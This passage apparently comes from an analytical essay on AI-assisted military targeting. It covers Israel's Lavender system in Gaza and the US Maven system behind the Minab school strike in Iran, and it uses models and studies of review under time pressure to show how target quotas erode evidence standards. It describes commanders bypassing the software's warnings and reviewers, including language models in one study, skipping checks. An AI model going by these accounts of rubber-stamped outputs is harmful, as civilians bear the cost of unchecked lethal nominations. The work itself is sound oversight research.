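The estimates could be quick and rough. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula. The formula compared the number of people still in a district, based on phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, with the number who normally lived there. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, the system showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The count missed people whose phones were off or out of power, and children without phones. The soldier thought calling residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

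The IDF says that it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, never by category, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. This contradicts the officers' account that a fixed number of civilian deaths was allowed for any strike on a junior militant.

### The officers who trusted the statistics

Some officers defended the method. B. said it had proven itself, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there, including B., had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said, and this made it easier.

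His argument is worth taking seriously because the alternative to Lavender in October 2023 may have been a grieving reservist with the same list of names and a strong wish for revenge. Critics usually compare the system with a careful analyst who has plenty of time. Nobody has published how often people made mistakes in the same work. If exhausted analysts were wrong 20 percent of the time, a system that was wrong 10 percent of the time would have spared lives, provided both nominated the same number of people.

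B.'s own testimony undermines that condition. He said the system nominated far more people than analysts ever had, and that officers lowered the threshold when people shouted at them for targets. People under pressure therefore chose the score at which a man became a target, even if the software computed the scores without emotion. There is also some evidence against the software's accuracy. Two people told the Post that an internal audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been, though the audit did not cover Lavender as a whole.

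Another source said it makes sense to spend an officer's time verifying a senior commander, but that for a junior militant you accept the margin of error and the risk to civilians, because in war there is no time to build a case against everyone. This is a coherent way to ration scarce analysts, but it fits badly with the law of proportionality, under which the harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attacking a junior militant offers less advantage, so it justifies less risk to the people around him, and attacking someone misidentified as a militant offers none.

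A third officer called the junior militants "garbage targets". He was surprised that the army bombed houses to kill them, but considered them more ethical targets than the empty high-rises it destroyed for deterrence.

### How far the testimony goes

The two investigations involve at most thirteen sources, and fewer if Abraham spoke to some of them twice. The Guardian's version, *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), draws on accounts that +972 shared with the newspaper, as Fortune noted, so it is not separate confirmation. The Post's investigation is better confirmation because it contains details that Abraham did not report, such as the change from two confirming sources to one. Some of the same people may still have spoken to both Abraham and the Post.

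The support varies a good deal from claim to claim.

| Claim | Sources in +972 | Washington Post report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff felt judged by the number of targets | One person from the directorate | No equivalent |
| Shouting for more targets, and a lower threshold on short days | B. | No equivalent |
| 1,200 names added because attacks had slowed | The officer who added them | No equivalent |
| Police and civil defence workers on the list | B., and another source on the training data | No equivalent |
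| Only check was that the target was male | B. and others | One person, "at certain times" |
| Limit of about 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant | Two officers | About 15, from soldiers' testimony to the group Breaking the Silence; 20, from The New York Times |

There is fairly good evidence that officers vetted targets less, but perhaps only three people say officers did so because someone was counting the targets they produced. These people may well be right, and their accounts fit the army's public pride in its output, but the accounts cannot establish how common the pressure was or how high up it began.

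Later work has mostly strengthened the better-supported claims. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* relays a 2025 New York Times report, which cited nine Israeli and American officials, that the army had used artificial intelligence to list potential targets for air strikes. This supports the claim that the lists existed but has little bearing on how superiors judged the people who worked with them.

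In 2026 Haaretz published accounts from former intelligence personnel. According to *IDF Vets*, a summary by the progressive news site Common Dreams, one veteran saw reservists with no intelligence background in the targeting directorate looking for "the small fry". They marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook or identified himself as Hamas. The veteran said that some of these people were members and some were fighters, but that they were unimportant. This supports the claim that the army was looking for very minor targets. It also suggests that people found some of these targets by hand, so Lavender cannot be the whole explanation.

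Legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview about it, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that because everyone in Gaza has a score, anyone above the chosen threshold becomes a target. They agree with +972, but they cite investigative journalism for what the army knows about people in Gaza, so they add legal and technical analysis rather than new witnesses. *Naza*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, presents soldiers' accounts of the army's methods. It may include new witnesses, but Abraham also reported both earlier investigations.

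The soldier who spoke to the Post did so anonymously because it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval. But outsiders cannot check what position he held, or whether B. could see how other units worked. In the sources' favour, all six in the Lavender investigation agreed to some degree that Hamas operates among civilians, and several admitted things that reflect badly on themselves.

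No one has published an order that sets a quota of targets, and the army has released no logs from Lavender. A useful log would record every change of the threshold and its date, the time an analyst spent on each name, and the names that analysts rejected. Anyone could then test B.'s claim by comparing the threshold on busy days with that on days short of targets. RUSI points out that nobody outside the army can fully judge whether the reports are true until the army opens its systems.

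In 2026 a manufacturer presented figures that at first seemed to provide some of this data. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata*, citing the Guardian, describes a slide shown at a London conference by Miki Edelstein, a reserve general and vice-president of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. According to the slide, the army's digital mapping program Tzayad had identified 850,000 "real-time intelligence targets" by the end of 2025, or more than 1,000 a day since the war began. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, said that it was hard to assess even 50 a day properly. Edelstein said that a human makes the final decision on every attack and that there had been more than 46,000 joint strikes, about one for every 18 entries. Elbit then told the Guardian that the 850,000 were operational data and system activity and did not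 represent actual enemy targets. If so, the ratio doesn't show how many targets anyone examined and rejected.

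## How does a demand for numbers lower the standard of evidence?

B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said that when the army was short of targets for the day, it attacked people with lower scores. The army has released no data on how this changed the target list, but a hypothetical example can show the arithmetic.

Suppose that 500,000 people live in a territory and 10,000 of them belong to an armed group. Software gives each person a score, and officers nominate everyone above a threshold. The numbers in this table are made up.

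| Threshold | Members nominated | Others nominated | Precision | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6,000 | 490 | 92% | – |
| Looser | 7,500 | 2,450 | 75% | 43% |
| Loosest | 8,500 | 9,800 | 46% | 12% |

This software is good by ordinary standards. At the strict threshold, it finds 60 percent of the members and wrongly picks out one non-member in a thousand. At the loosest threshold, it wrongly picks out one in fifty. Non-members outnumber members 49 to 1, so even that low error rate produces 9,800 wrong picks, more than the number of members it finds.

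Marginal precision is the share of correct nominations among those added by the latest loosening of the threshold. Moving from the strict threshold to the looser one adds 3,460 names, of which 1,500 are members, or 43 percent. The next step adds 8,350 names, of which 1,000 are members, or 12 percent. A commander who hears that precision has fallen from 92 to 75 percent may accept the change, but he might decide differently if he heard that most of the new names were wrong. Overall precision is higher than marginal precision because it still includes the 6,490 names from the strict list, which the change does not affect.

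A real system might lose precision faster or more slowly. But if the score carries any information, people just below a threshold are on average less likely to be members than people above it.

### Five hundred names a day

Now suppose the unit must deliver 500 names a day, and nobody ever orders it to lower the threshold. The strict list lasts 13 days, and on each of them the unit nominates about 462 members and 38 others.

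On the fourteenth day the unit has to find its 500 names among people who scored too low the day before. The daily report shows 500 names throughout, but for the next week only about 217 of them are members and 283 are not. After that the number of members falls to about 60 a day, with 440 others, and the unit can continue at that rate for more than two weeks.

New intelligence slows the decline in the evidence threshold. If it produced 500 well-supported names a day, the threshold could stay where it was indefinitely. The threshold has to fall when the daily quota exceeds the supply of well-supported names, and an officer who sees only the number of names can't tell when that happens.

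### Why an old accuracy check doesn't cover new names

Suppose officers properly checked the strict list at the start, drawing 300 names at random and finding 92 percent of them correct. If they apply that rate to the loosest list, they will expect about 1,460 mistakes among its 18,300 names, but there are actually 9,800. The sample was sound, but it covered only the 6,490 people on the strict list, not the 11,810 added later. The army's sample for Lavender, which found 90 percent accuracy, has the same limit if officers later lowered the threshold.

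A new sample from the whole list would help, since it would give about 46 percent. A sample of only the latest additions would be even better, because those are the names somebody is deciding whether to add.

An outdated accuracy figure may also lead people to check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts, 30 percent of which contained an error. When they were told that the rate was 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so this is weak evidence about tired officers, but a person who believes that a list is 92 percent correct would plausibly also stop checking.

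A broader definition of "member" can raise measured precision. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,450 non-members on the middle list are policemen, clerks and rescue workers employed by the armed group's government. If the checkers count them as members, measured precision rises from 75 to 90 percent, although the software and the names have not changed.

The broader definition lowers the software's recall, the share of members it finds, which people quote less often than precision. If the group's government employs 30,000 such people, the software has now found 9,000 of 40,000 "members" instead of 7,500 of 10,000. A commander who asks only about precision won't hear that the software misses most of the people it is supposed to find.

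### Minutes per name

Ten analysts who each work ten hours have 6,000 minutes between them. If they receive 100 nominations, they can spend an hour on each. With 1,000 nominations, they can spend six minutes on each, and with 6,000, one minute. At B.'s 20 seconds per name, they could review 18,000.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, states the limit as an inequality. The number of outputs, multiplied by the time needed to review each one properly, must not exceed the time reviewers have. The paper gives the number of mistakes that get through as Vp(1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p is the share that are wrong and d is the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. The institution learns only from the mistakes it catches, which number Vpd.

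In the invented case, V stays at 500 names a day, which leaves 12 minutes per name, but p rises from about 8 percent to 88 percent as the unit works down the list. If the analysts always catch half the mistakes, they miss about 19 a day at the start and about 220 a day at the end.

The problem gets worse if the daily quota is 500 approved targets. At the end of the list, 500 nominations yield only about 280 approvals, made up of 60 members and 220 people approved by mistake. To approve 500, the unit has to nominate nearly 900 people a day, which leaves less than seven minutes for each. The unit also has to replace every name that a careful analyst rejects, usually with a weaker one.

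Even a sensible reviewer checks less under this kind of load. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office where the same staff check AI outputs and handle everything else in the queue. Each minute of checking delays all the work behind it, so the busier the staff are, the riskier an output has to look before it is worth checking. But more checks are worthwhile when an undetected mistake would do more harm. In targeting, most of that harm falls on the people in the targeted house rather than on the unit, so a unit that weighs only the consequences for itself will check too little.

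### Rewarding the task that can be counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their staff would respond to a bonus. Their explanation is that most jobs consist of several tasks, and a bonus for one of them draws effort away from the rest. In the simplest case there are two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first, but measures it perfectly. The best bonus is then

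bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured task and B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured one. The factor k is the amount of time that the unmeasured task loses for each hour that the bonus adds to the measured task. (If the measurement is noisy and workers dislike risk, the full formula makes the bonus smaller.)

Suppose finding targets is measured and checking them is not, and an extra hour of finding takes 40 minutes from checking, so k is two-thirds. If an hour of checking is worth 1.5 times as much as an hour of finding, the formula gives a bonus of zero. If checking is worth more than that, the bonus is negative, and the army would do better to pay its analysts to find targets more slowly.

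No army is known to pay its analysts by the target, but an officer who hopes for promotion, or who wants his superior to stop shouting, has much the same incentive as someone on a bonus. The model's conclusion depends on nobody measuring how well analysts check their targets. An army that regularly counted wrong nominations could reward analysts for checking targets as well as for finding them, although it would have to establish after each strike whether the nomination had been right.

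The pressure can also grow over time, because superiors tend to treat one period's output as the minimum for the next. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The classic example is the Soviet factory, where a manager who beat the plan got a harder one the following year, so managers produced less than they could. Analysts might also hold back some good nominations, which would not lower the standard of evidence. In a war, though, the first period is unusual because the unit is drawing on a target bank that took years to fill. If 500 a day becomes the minimum during the first 13 days of the invented case, the unit is committed to a rate that only the best part of its list could supply. There is no evidence that the Israeli army turned Kochavi's 100 targets a day into such a minimum.

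*Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) models a situation closer to an analyst's working day. A police officer can shirk, do "guaranteed" work such as minor arrests, or take on a long investigation that succeeds with probability p. A supervisor checks with probability m and imposes a penalty z on any officer who has no results. Guaranteed work avoids the penalty, but the long investigation carries an expected penalty of (1 − p)mz because the supervisor can't distinguish an unsuccessful investigation from shirking. More supervision therefore reduces both shirking and difficult work, even among officers who care about the public. An analyst who spends two days on a doubtful name and finds that the man is a plumber is in the same position, because the work may have saved a family but adds nothing to his count.

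Eckhouse tested the model on Compstat, a system that New York's police introduced in 1994 and many other cities copied. Under Compstat, police chiefs track crime and arrest figures and question local commanders about them at regular meetings. Using data from 1990 to 2013, she compared each of 47 large American cities before and after it adopted the system, allowing for nationwide changes from year to year. Adoption was associated with at least 3,500 more minor arrests per city each year, or about 12 percent of the median. With New York included, the estimate was over 20,000. She found no fall in serious crime.

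She also found a sign that staff were changing the records. On average, police marked 6.8 percent of reported rapes as "unfounded", meaning they had concluded that the rape did not happen. That share rose by 1.9 percentage points after a city adopted Compstat. The equivalent shares for murder and car theft did not meaningfully change, so better record-keeping is unlikely to explain the rise.

This is good evidence that counting changes what armed officials spend their time on. It is weaker evidence about the standard of proof, because Eckhouse did not measure how many of the extra arrests were unjustified. Cities also chose when to adopt Compstat, and she acknowledges that an unmeasured local change at the same time could have affected the results. The finding about rape reports is also a warning about targeting records, because a unit that decides for itself who counted as a militant can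 improve its figures without doing better work.

### Less time, more approvals

The study that comes closest to measuring marginal precision is about patents. American patent examiners get fewer hours per application each time they move up a grade, typically 10 to 15 percent fewer, and examiners at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

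The data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29 percent higher than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Following the same examiners over time rules out the possibility that the office simply promotes lenient ones. However, a promotion may change more than the time examiners have, since senior staff also have more experience and perhaps more confidence.

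Patent examiners grant more applications when they are short of time because, as Frakes and Wasserman point out, the law presumes an application to be valid and the examiner has to find a reason to refuse it. Under the IDF's written procedure, the presumption is against a nomination, so a shortage of time should produce fewer targets. But the officers who spoke to +972 said a nomination stood unless they found something wrong with it. If so, the patent study applies directly, though it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Examiners spend 19 hours on an average application, and nobody knows whether the results hold for decisions that take minutes or seconds.

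The evidence on radiologists is more mixed. In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya discusses a pilot study in which five radiologists each read 12 abdominal scans at their normal speed and another 12 faster. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. Sokolovskaya said that a larger study at several hospitals should confirm the result.

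Others doubt there is a general rule. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin found that many of the studies rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of images. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of scans that radiologists misread with similar scans they read correctly. Average reading times for CT scans were nearly the same, at 25.8 minutes for the misread scans and 25.0 for the others. But the samples were small, and radiologists may slow down for difficult scans, which would hide any harm from speed.

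AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports a larger difference, with an average of 46.6 examinations in shifts with a mistake and 34.1 in shifts without one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shift with more examinations has more chances for a mistake. Even if radiologists got one examination in a hundred wrong at any speed, the shifts with mistakes would still be busier on average.

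Sokolovskaya's experiment is the best of the three for judging the effect of hurrying, because the same people read at both speeds. Its results apply fairly well to an analyst who misses children in a courtyard in drone footage, but less well to one deciding from phone records whether a man is a militant, since looking longer at the same records may not help.

### People checking a machine's proposals

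Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the experimenters said came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

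Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, those with a little more about 25 percent, and those with the most about 16 percent. People switched 3 to 4 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from that of a worse picture.

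In 2025 the experimenters repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample, of similar age and education. In the easier rounds where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, whether or not the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the probability of following its advice, estimated by regression, was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

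Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Taken alone, this suggests that soldiers would reject many good nominations and let few bad ones through.

The experiment differs from targeting in two ways that matter more than the cadets' age. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer with a Lavender nomination started from the machine's answer. Participants also had no daily quota of hostile aircraft to identify. Kahn and colleagues also warn that an army can cause the same errors by instructing its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The cadets' good judgement would be little protection against such an instruction.

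Two other papers deal with time pressure more directly. The first, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI advice, with a time limit on half of the images. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 percent of cases it led them to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. The time limit made these errors larger, because hurried experts relied more heavily on the AI, but it did not make them more frequent.

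The study's finding is a reason to worry about officers who hurriedly estimate how many civilians are in a building, starting from a figure supplied by software, because they can be wrong by two people or by twenty. Errors don't vary in size when the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a man is a militant, and the study gives no reason to expect haste to produce more wrong answers to those questions.

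*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, summarises earlier experiments in which hurried people tended to stick with whatever came first, whether that was the recommendation or their own view. This would explain why the cadets rejected so much good advice, and it suggests that the order of steps matters at least as much as the number of seconds. But forming a view first takes time, and a unit short of targets is likely to drop that step early.

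Software can also make checking faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court files worked more than 25 percent faster with an AI assistant and were 6 percent more accurate. If targeting software had the same effect, an army could check a third more names in the same time without lowering its standard. That would cover a moderate rise in output, but not a tenfold one. The court reviewers also had an easier question, since they could look for the required document in a claimant's papers, while an analyst with a complete file may still be unable to tell who was holding the phone.

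*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of the screen on which people check an AI agent's work. With the new screen, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A commander who asked them whether it had helped would have got a misleading answer.

Changes in checking over weeks and months are harder to study in a laboratory. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of AI-written computer code. As they gained experience, they approved more of it and wrote 28 percent fewer comments, and those whose approvals rose the most tended to cut back their comments the most. The paper favours habit as the explanation, but it cannot rule out that the reviewers had good reason to trust the code. The same doubt applies to B.'s account of officers who dropped their fuller checks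 once they believed that Lavender was usually right. They may have been responding sensibly to a good accuracy figure. If the threshold then fell, that figure was out of date, and the officers had already dropped the checks that might have revealed this.

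## Did the push for scale affect American targeting in Iran?

The United States and Israel began their joint war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and one of the buildings they hit was a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Some Israeli sources have said that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they found, but no American officer has said this. Journalists and military investigators have, however, traced the Minab mistake back more than ten years, in far more detail than anyone has published about any single strike in Gaza.

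### From data feeds to a strike order

American staff prepared targets with the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps from raw data to an attack. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images for objects of interest and put a yellow box around each one, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. A user selects one of these objects as a target. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons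 that could attack it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

A large language model, which so far has been Anthropic's Claude, lets users ask the system questions in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the project said such models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

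Maven's supporters mostly cite its speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people in its cell instead of more than 2,000. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. An anonymous official told the reporter Katrina Manson that language models make targeting another five times faster. Together, these claims imply a rise from about 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then to 5,000, but no published daily total for Iran comes near 5,000.

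Palantir sells the system, so its claims call for more caution. CSIS's estimate that there are now about 80,000 users relies on Palantir's claim that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. Several of CSIS's descriptions of what the language tools do also come from unpublished Palantir documents.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then. The test also measured object recognition in pictures, which is a different problem from knowing what people use a building for.

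CSIS nevertheless concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from the system's design, in which people check the software's labels, and gives no error rates. The best support for its view comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven. He said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

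Suppose that a target file used to take 100 minutes on that pattern, 97 to gather the data and three to analyze it. Software that cut the gathering to seven minutes would make the work ten times faster without shortening the analysis. Another fivefold gain would leave two minutes for the whole file, so the analyst would have to skip part of the analysis. Cukor was presumably speaking loosely, but a tenfold gain in speed can preserve the analysis in a way that a fiftyfold gain can't, provided somebody still spends the three minutes checking whether the data is right.

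### What the target totals show

The rate of 1,000 targets a day lasted one day. Airwars quotes the American military's claim of more than 2,000 targets in the first four days, so days two through four averaged about 330 each. Central Command's total of more than 11,000 after 29 days implies about 360 a day over the remaining 25 days.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
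| United States in Iran, first 24 hours, 2026 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| United States in Iran, first four days | Over 2,000 | About 500 |
| United States in Iran, first 29 days | Over 11,000 | About 380 |
| Israel in Gaza, to 1 November 2023 | 11,000 | 440 to 480 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of the September 2024 escalation | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days in June 2025 | 900 | 75 |
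| United States in Yemen, 52 days in 2025 | Over 1,000 | About 20 |
| US-led coalition against ISIS, first six months | Just over 3,000 | About 17 |

The American first-day figure comes from CSIS, the 29-day total from Central Command, and the other target figures from Airwars. Airwars gets the higher Gaza average by dividing by 23 days, although 25 had passed since 7 October.

Airwars found that the two air forces in the Iran campaign together hit more than twice as many targets a day as Israel did in Gaza. The Americans alone averaged about 500 targets a day over the first four days, which is close to the Israeli rate in Gaza but roughly 25 times the pace of the American campaign in Yemen a year earlier.

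This increase isn't by itself evidence of lower standards. Iran is a large state with air bases, shipyards and radar stations, many of which are easy to identify and hard to move. The Houthis in Yemen had far fewer such targets. American officials had also been developing targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays a Washington Post report. The first day's total is therefore a poor measure of how many good targets the staff could find in a day, with or without Maven.

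Officials presented the totals as progress. The military described the first 24 hours as roughly "double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, and on 5 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign was "accelerating, not decelerating". He may have meant firepower, since the target totals rose at a fairly steady rate after the first day.

In the first weeks of the war, the Pentagon mainly released the number of targets struck, which reached 13,000, and information about the weapons used, according to a November 2026 Atlantic article summarised by the news agency Wattan. It refused reporters' requests for more, citing security. A military has good reasons to keep details of its targets secret during a war, but publishing only the number of targets gives commanders a reason to care about that number and leaves outsiders unable to judge the targets.

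### A school in an old file

The school building in Minab was once inside the compound of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to an analysis of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Later images showed a playground and sports markings. The American target database still listed the site as military.

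An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors had already criticised its weaknesses in 2020.

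The New York Times reported that planners used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dates from about 2019, several years after the wall went up, and should have shown a building with its own wall and entrances. Its age is therefore a poor explanation for the mistake. To catch the mistake, someone had to look at the imagery closely enough to ask what the building was.

Newswav reports that officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war. The school was probably not among them, since its entry was more than ten years old, but each new location needed attention from the same analysts. President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault then shortened the time for finalising targets, according to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

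The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the target-development software repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored the warnings. Analysts could not update everything before the attack began. Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two of the sources as saying that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

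This is the closest American parallel to B.'s account of a lower threshold on days when targets were short. A warning marks an entry with weaker evidence, so a commander who approves it unchecked accepts a nomination that the normal rule would have held back. The parallel is imperfect because a low Lavender score meant that a man looked less like a known militant, while an old date means only that nobody has looked recently. A runway recorded in 2013, for example, is probably still there. Commanders also had a reason to hurry, because an opening attack depends on surprise and delay might have let missiles and officers move. That reason is much weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years.

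It is also unclear whether anyone did the vetting that American doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear from The Decoder's account whether the review included this vetting.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school. EFE's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Airwars (2026) puts the toll at a minimum of 157, and Iranian state media have reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

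### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, according to the Bloomberg account. Reuters reported on 5 March that investigators in a first internal inquiry considered American forces the likely attackers, as Stewart and Ali (2026) note in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Soon afterwards, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible. The administration had at first tried to blame Iran.

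A general from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command kept that version. Cohen found that by early July nobody had ordered the last of three standard damage reviews, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. His sources called this unprecedented for such an important strike. One of them said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A US official instead told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the standard review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and needed more examination.

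About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was still going on. On 27 November, after the elections, EFE reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack in testimony to the House in May, but Washington has not formally accepted responsibility. In September, a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable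 grounds to consider it a war crime.

The fullest account of the investigation so far is Bloomberg's report of September 2026, which relies on anonymous officials. They described a series of preventable lapses rather than one decisive error: flawed intelligence, old imagery, too much reliance on AI and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays the report, staff in earlier conflicts could take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check that each fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this in minutes.

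In this account, "reliance on AI" means that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or any gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The officials and the company may both be right, since staff may have relied on Maven for a check it was never designed to do.

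Palantir has since added tools that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. If that is true, software could have done some of this checking before the war, and nobody had made it a priority.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN reported that the software warned of old intelligence and senior commanders overrode it, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on software that gave no such warning. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the target database but not in Maven, or if the commanders who saw them were not the staff who trusted Maven. The difference matters for judging who was at fault. Staff who wrongly believe that software has checked the files need better training or better software, whereas a commander who sees the warning and proceeds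 has chosen to accept the risk. CNN's version is much stronger evidence of pressure for targets. Only the unpublished report could show which account is closer to what happened at Minab.

### Fewer people to look at the site

No one from a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to officials involved in the investigation. These teams map where civilians are, estimate how many people are present and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. The school was operating openly, and a reviewer from one of these teams would have had a good chance of noticing its playground.

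The Pentagon had been expanding its work to reduce civilian harm since 2022 under a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war. Current and former officials told her that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. More than a dozen current and former national security staff also said that the administration had lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a database of records on civilian harm and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

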